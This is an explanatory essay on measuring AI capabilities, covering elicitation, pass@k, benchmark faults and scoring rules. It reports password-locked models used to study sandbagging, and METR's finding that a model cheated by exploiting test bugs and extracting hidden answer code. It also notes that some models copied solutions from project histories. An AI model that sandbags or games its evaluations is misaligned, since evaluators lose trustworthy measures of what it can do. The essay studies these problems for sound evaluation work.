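The easiest method is to improve the prompt. Naming the language of each sentence helped only slightly in Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests, but worked examples took GPT-4 from failure to near-perfect scores on some of Hardt's nested clauses. Tools can also take over part of the task, as when software kept track of the position in the Tower of Hanoi.

An evaluator can also use more computation, either by letting the model write more reasoning before it answers, which relieves the computation limit discussed earlier, or by letting it try the same problem many times. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model hard puzzles about colouring the points of a network. The model solved 12% of them in one attempt, but it solved every one at least once when given 2,048 attempts at each.

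Fine-tuning changes the model itself. After long training on problems with checkable answers, a version of the same small model solved 96% of the colouring puzzles in a single attempt.

These gains come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method works best in general. The AI Security Institute cites research that found gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computation in training. That is a large effect, but this is a single range for all the methods, so an evaluator can't tell from it how much they would miss by leaving one out.

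A higher score also doesn't show that the model had the ability beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, informally distinguish prompts that reveal a capability from prompts that supply it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a tester who wants French words translated may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

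Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a good prompt that nobody has tried. Cole and Bruner saw the same difficulty in the claim that any group would do equally well in some situation or other.

### Models with a known hidden skill

To test how well elicitation works, an experimenter needs a model whose hidden ability she already knows about. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured how much ability there was to recover by scoring each model with the password, and tried to recover it without the password.

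The tasks were solving programming and mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model can learn so little from a one-letter answer.

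One solved problem is not enough to teach programming, so in these cases the training must have revealed a skill that was already there. Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password.

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they received. An evaluator who had only such demonstrations would have underestimated them. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. When the task was explaining faulty code, even good demonstrations left a gap,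 probably because the model could not imitate them well.

If an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one, she can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining faulty code.

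It worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution. If a model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has about a 6% chance of including a correct solution, so there is usually nothing to reward.

These locks may be easier to remove than obstacles that arise naturally. They depend on a simple rule about a password, and most of the models had received extra training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. Unlocking very small models that were trained from scratch with the lock in place took two to four times as many demonstrations. A password lock is also only a rough stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

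The experiments show that a little fine-tuning can uncover a hidden skill, but not whether it has done so in a model whose abilities an evaluator doesn't know. As a control, she can give the same demonstrations to a similar model that she has good reason to think lacks the skill. Suppose four demonstrations raise the first model's score from 10% to 70% and the second model's from 10% to 12%. The demonstrations alone evidently don't teach the skill, so the first model probably had most of it already. If both models reach 70%, she has no evidence that either had it before.

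### What many attempts can show

If a model's attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so pass@50 is about 92%. The same model scores 5% on this problem if the tester allows only one attempt.

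In practice testers don't know p, so they generate more than k answers, count the correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include at least one correct answer. If 2 out of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, there are 120 possible selections. In 56 of these, all three answers are wrong, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64 out of 120, or 53%.

A high pass@k is most useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good automated tests can run 50 programs and keep the one that passes. A patient with 50 different diagnoses is not much better off, even if one of them is right.

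Guessing is a separate problem. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI researchers often use as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 0.1% chance of answering a given question correctly in one attempt, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. False passes that hardly affect the score with one attempt can therefore account for most of it with many attempts.

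A tester can reduce this problem by giving credit only when both the answer is right and the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 1% of its attempts, but only one in twenty of those answers comes from sound reasoning. With 1,024 attempts, it is almost certain to get the answer right at least once, but it has only a 40% chance of doing so with sound reasoning even once.

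The person or program checking the reasoning can make mistakes too, and these also accumulate. If a checker wrongly approves one in twenty flawed solutions, a model that reaches the right answer in 1% of its attempts and never reasons soundly would also score 40%.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which do much better than their base models when given a single attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the training had added an ability or only made the model use an existing one more reliably. They gave both kinds of model many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

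The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

For example, suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.05. After training, it solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

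| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not give models new reasoning abilities. The base model also solved almost every AIME problem that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, they also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and it was typical of the base model's own solutions. They contrast this with distillation, in which developers train a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model they tested solved more problems than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

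They considered whether the correct answers could be lucky guesses. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, they note, and the curves for programming looked like those for mathematics. They also read the models' solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these and reasoned soundly at least once on 24, compared with 23 out of 25 for the trained model. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 out of 6 clear cases for the base model and 4 out of 6 for the trained one. The samples are very small, but they show that some of the base models' rare successes came from sound reasoning.

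Part of the gain at k = 1 may not come from better reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and without them the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Training that taught a model only to attempt the question and put its answer in the right place would still raise the score. Such training would remove a task demand without changing the model's competence.

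Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach right answers by flawed reasoning, so pass@k makes them look better than they are. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version, using another language model to check the reasoning. When answers counted only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams all the way to k = 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it came out after the developers had finished collecting the base model's training data.

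The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's physics questions.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average success rate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Sound solutions beat this average by 0.56 and flawed ones fall short of it by 0.14, so training makes sound solutions more common. But it still rewards a flawed solution whenever the answer happens to be right. When they repeated the training, many correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning.

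Their reply shows that grading only the final answers can exaggerate what a base model can do on difficult problems. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning models have a new ability. A language model checked the reasoning, though the researchers ran it several times on each solution and inspected some of the hardest cases by hand. The checker also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so a base model that skipped steps would lose credit even if it had worked them out. Writing out every step is a separate task demand, and reasoning models have had a lot of practice at it.

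Wu and colleagues found that one trained model solved 48 questions that its base model had failed on every attempt, but failed 175 that the base model had solved at least once. On leg-counting puzzles, training raised the score for a single attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a question and gets 1,000 attempts, it will solve the question at least once with probability 0.63. Testing the same model twice would make 23% of such questions look lost and another 23% look gained. But chance alone would produce similar numbers of losses and gains, and the 175 losses far outnumber the 48 gains. So the training probably made some correct solutions harder to reach, and the 48 gains are weak evidence of new abilities.

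### Training models from the beginning

Nobody outside the companies that build these models knows exactly what the base models learned from, so it is hard to say what later training added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The base models were trained only on problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty, and gave credit only when every step and the answer were correct.

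On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those and on harder problems. Training on much harder problems, or only on ones the model had already mastered, did not reliably do this. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides had tested different parts of the difficulty range. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on familiar problems and can extend its ability to slightly harder ones.

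The original training data also had to include some material from the setting of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. If less than about 1% of that data came from a setting, reinforcement learning did not help the models transfer their skill to it.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can get a model to combine two skills it has learned separately. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with questions about invented people. To answer, a model had to combine a fact it had memorised with one in the text it was given. They first taught the model each skill by demonstration, then used reinforcement learning on questions that needed both. The model improved greatly, even on questions about kinds of relationship it had never been trained to answer. Models that had learned only one of the skills generalised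 much less well.

*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, reports the opposite. Models learned each of two skills well, often scoring above 69%, but almost always failed problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could take a model from solving chains of two sub-problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen examples of two-part chains. A model that could solve the separate parts but had seen no chains didn't improve.

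Differences in the training may explain much of this. Cheng and colleagues rewarded their model for answering questions that needed both skills, and it could already answer between a quarter and a third of them. The *OMEGA* models never practised on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve*, the model without examples started on chains of at least three parts, which it may have solved too rarely to earn any reward. Reinforcement learning failed on mathematics problems in some of the password-locked models for the same reason.

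A base model can therefore have all the parts of an ability without having the ability. A pupil may know her multiplication tables and how to add, but not how to multiply 47 by 38. If she learns how in ten minutes, the lesson has taught her something, though a classmate who didn't know the tables would have needed months. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that even if a base language model never produces a complete solution, training may succeed because the necessary parts are there.

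Results are easier to interpret when a teacher supplies the missing reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from three families. Because the guidance brought in reasoning from outside, the gain is good evidence that the models could learn, but little evidence that they already knew how to solve the problems.

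### Novices in a biology laboratory

The evaluators who elicit a model's abilities are usually experts, and a beginner might not get the same help from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

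The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.76).

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

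Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that people with models succeeded on a typical task about 1.4 times as often as those without, but the interval around that estimate includes no benefit. These results are a good reason to run a larger trial. Someone who cited them without the main result would be following the asymmetric rule.

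Hong and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the models had the necessary knowledge and the novices failed to draw it out. They note that 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and that the four hours of training beforehand may have been too little. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and on another task the models themselves often gave wrong information.

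Hong and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks may exaggerate how much the models help beginners. Experts write the questions, and they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question next time, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Some of the work also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers think both explanations may be right but do not say how much each contributed.

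A future trial could separate these explanations by giving some participants several weeks of practice with language models on unrelated problems. If poor prompting was the main obstacle, these participants should benefit more from the models in the laboratory than participants without the practice. If they don't, the main obstacle was probably the models themselves or the limits of what text can teach.

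Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models, better software around them or more experienced users could change the result.

### Belief and precaution

For someone deciding whether to release a model, it may not matter much whether fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability or creates it. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with a suitable computer can train the model further. If a few hundred examples are enough to make it dangerous, the public faces the same risk whether or not the ability was there before. But a psychologist or a historian of the technology would want to know whether it was.

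A safety decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% probability that a model could give serious help to an attacker. If it can, releasing it without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards that prevent the harm would cost 20 units. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so the developer should add the safeguards, as it should at any probability above 2%. The developer then acts as if the model had the ability, although everyone involved thinks it probably doesn't.

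The evaluator should still report 5%. If she writes that the model has the ability, a researcher studying when such abilities appear may record a success that nobody observed. Her caution may also count twice. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%, but she reports 5% to be safe. The developer, which has already allowed for the harm in its calculation, will then pay 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 10.

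Unnecessary safeguards can keep a useful model from people who need it, so evaluators also have reason to guard against false positives. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a protocol for risks from autonomous systems that tries not to be overly conservative. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that an evaluator may overestimate a model if she wrongly treats some of its failures as spurious, that is, as not reflecting a real limit on what it can do.

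An evaluator can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the original test score, the score after elicitation and any margin she has added for methods she didn't try. The developer can then use all three to choose safeguards. If a better test later lowers the probability from 5% to 1%, the developer can drop the safeguards without anyone having to withdraw a claim that the model had the ability.

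## Benchmark scores: faulty tests, empty successes and rules of counting

The score an evaluator starts with may be wrong because the benchmark rejected a correct answer (a false negative) or accepted one that doesn't show the ability being tested (a false positive). Even when the marking is sound, the score depends on what the testers count as a pass.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One checks that the problem is gone, and the other that everything else still works. The model has to pass every test.

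The programmers who fixed the original problem wrote these tests to check their own solution, so a different but equally good fix may fail. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests. Experts reviewed 1,699 tasks, and the company published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, and nobody knew whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

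OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
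| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task of the first kind, the original programmer had added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests try to load a function with that name, which doesn't appear in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails before the tests check its solution. In a task of the second kind, the programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

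OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362.

A failure is also more likely to be the test's fault when the model is better, even if the test stays the same. Suppose no model can pass the 82 faulty tasks. A model that solves half of the 418 sound tasks will fail 209 of them and all 82 faulty ones, so faulty tests account for 28% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks will fail only 21 of them, so faulty tests account for 80% of its failures.

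An auditor who examines only failures can find correct answers that the tests rejected, but not wrong answers that they accepted. The table shows what might happen to a model that passes 400 of the 500 tasks.

| Treatment | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Remove the 82 faulty tasks, if the model had failed them all | 400 | 418 | 96% |
| Remove the 82 faulty tasks, if the model had passed 31 of them | 369 | 418 | 88% |

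The last row is realistic, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that a later version of the software had a setting with that name. Neither correction accounts for incomplete repairs that passed weak tests in the 362 tasks outside the audit.

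OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

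This audit also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

The model with the best score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, must have passed many of the broken tasks. It failed only 144 tasks, so even if all of those were broken, it passed at least 105 of the 249 on the engineers' list. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 of the 249, so at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had a different main fault, such as tests that were too strict. It may have guessed from the surrounding code what those tests required, or it may have seen the solution before.

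*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Tasks with weak tests are solvable, so this audit would not have counted them. If tasks with weak tests are excluded, OpenAI's two figures would be about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

Mathematics problems have shorter answers, but the stored answer can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems, most of them kept secret by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have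 scored 58%.

The corrections raised models' scores but left their order much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics, but not to how much mathematics any of them could do.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A model may pass because it saw the questions and answers during training. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so in one case when given only the task's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but the examples don't show how many points this added to any score.

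New questions can give an estimate of how much leaked questions raise a model's score. James Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites results from SciEval, a science benchmark that can generate fresh questions. GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of the fresh ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and the fresh questions may also have been harder. A model trained before the published questions appeared would be a good control. If it also did much worse on the fresh questions, leaks could not explain the whole difference in GPT-4's scores.

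A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Psychologists met a similar problem long before computers. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping.

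More sums of the usual kind would have produced more correct answers without exposing the mistake. Pfungst needed a condition in which arithmetic and face-reading would give different results. The nearly impossible programming tasks served the same purpose for OpenAI, because a model that relied only on the description and the code should have failed nearly all of them.

### Definitions without use

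Exams for people contain only a few questions on each subject, and they work because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write bad ones. Anyone who gives the correct definition can probably recognise a haiku too.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal argument. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. There is one correct interpretation, f*, and a limited set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

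if a person's f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

Passing the keystone therefore proves that a person understands the concept, but not that a model does if its mistakes can differ from any that people make. Such a model may answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

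To measure it, they used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often the models then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Best model's failures | Worst model's failures |
|---|---|---|
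| Say whether something is an example | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 23% | 62% |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 29% | 52% |

(The published figures for the first task are twice as high, because the researchers rescaled them so that 1 means guessing.)

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

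The experiment gives good reason to trust a model's definition less than a person's. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts, because using a concept can require other abilities. For instance, a model that receives text as tokens has no direct access to sounds, which could make rhyming difficult, though that can't explain the failures in game theory. People who can define a concept also misapply it sometimes. Mancoridis and colleagues argued from examples that their models' mistakes were unlike human ones, but they didn't give the same tasks to a group of people. If people who had defined the concepts correctly failed only 5% of the tasks, the evidence that the models lacked the concepts would be much stronger.

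A second, automatic test had a model write a question, answer it, and later grade its own answer. The model also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose, to check that it wasn't approving everything. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the rescaled measure. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model that understood the concept would not contradict itself. But a slip in arithmetic or an ambiguous question could also produce a contradiction, so treating every contradiction as a misunderstanding can mistake other errors for missing competence.

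### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask how a model reached a correct answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) for both the rule and the resulting grid.

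In one puzzle, the rule is to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was instead to find the colours that appear least often and choose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule has nothing to do with the middle, but it fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles and people solved 73%. But according to Mitchell, who took part in the study, the models stated the intended rule for only about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people. If o3 was typical of the three models, it solved about 54% of the puzzles with the intended rule, fewer than the 66% or so that people solved that way.

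The study also found the opposite error, where accuracy made the models look less able than they were. When the models received the grids as images, they solved only 4% to 7% of the puzzles without extra tools, and they often misjudged the size of the grid. Yet a substantial share of the rules they stated were the intended ones.

A stated rule may not be the one the model followed, but in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the grid matched the rule. A more serious worry is that the people saw colours while the models received numbers. Numbers have an order and colours don't, so the text format may have led the models to rules like Claude's. To test this, an experimenter could reassign the numbers at random and repeat the puzzles. A model that had understood "middle" would choose the same colour as before.

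A model that uses an unintended rule may still have a general method, as Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of unfamiliar ways of adding suggests. But Claude's rule will fail on many rows, and a test with more rows would expose it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with 1,600 new puzzles and ten test grids for each. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

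If a model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 1% of the time. If it knew the rule for 63.5% of the puzzles and got every grid wrong on the rest, it would get all ten right on 63.5% of them. A result between these suggests that a model has dependable rules for some puzzles and partial or fragile ones for others. Requiring ten correct grids can also be too strict. A model that knew a rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would fail this test 40% of the time.

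### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a later benchmark in the same tradition, made up of simple games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and scores higher by using fewer actions. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, connects each model to the games through a harness, which shows the model the state of the game and passes on its next move.

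In July 2026 OpenAI complained that this harness had made its model GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. In long games it also lost the earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

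OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its explanation was specific and easy to test. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on a set of unpublished games.

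| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each rather than $26,000 to $50,000.

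The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns an unfamiliar game when it must choose what to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning. The 99.9% score measures how well it learns when it can build on that reasoning. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the second condition is closer to how people play in this respect. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with this harness. On that view, the competence includes choosing good notes to make up for the lost reasoning.

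The Provider Adapter preserves what the model has already worked out and adds no strategy of its own, so it probably didn't solve the games for the model. Sol had similar help in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%, although on different games. A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs, including a maze solver, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

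Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's lead is still very large, but some of the reported gap came from the harness.

### Three answers to one question about cheating

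METR measures AI models by their time horizon. Its staff give a model more than 100 programming tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. A model has a 50% time horizon of ten hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself needs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

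| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds three times and fails twice without cheating, and cheats on the other five attempts. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards those attempts.

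The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for someone who wants work done within the rules. It reflects both a model's skill and its tendency to cheat, so a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for that task. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Better wording could therefore raise the figure without making the model any better at programming.

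The figure of over 270 hours measures how well Sol can get a passing mark by any means. Some of the skills involved may matter to an evaluator who is worried about hacking, but the figure is a poor estimate of how well Sol writes software.

Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated gives a fair measure of its honest programming skill only if those attempts resembled the rest, and here they probably didn't. Several of the long tasks had no attempts left, which helps to explain the very wide confidence interval. The estimate of 71 hours is too high if Sol cheated mainly when it couldn't find an honest solution, but the bias could be small if it cheated whenever it noticed a loophole.

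A student who copies in an exam may or may not know the material, and no rule for marking his paper will show which. His teacher has to give him another exam where he can't see his neighbour's work. Similarly, METR could close the loopholes and repeat the tasks on which Sol cheated. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

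### Reporting a score so that readers can judge it

Auditors should sample passes as well as failures, and reviewers should judge the answers without knowing how the test marked them. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers examine 50 passes and 50 failures, chosen at random, and find that 5 of the passes were undeserved and 20 of the failures were correct answers. That suggests about 80 undeserved passes and 80 wrongly rejected answers across all 1,000 tasks, so the errors cancel out and the score stays at 80%. An audit of the failures alone would have raised it to 88%. Estimates from samples this small are rough, so a larger audit would be better.

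Some faults are easier to correct before any model takes the test. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all 1,600 of their puzzles at that stage and corrected inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of them. Because no model had been tested yet, they could not favour one by checking the items it had failed more closely.

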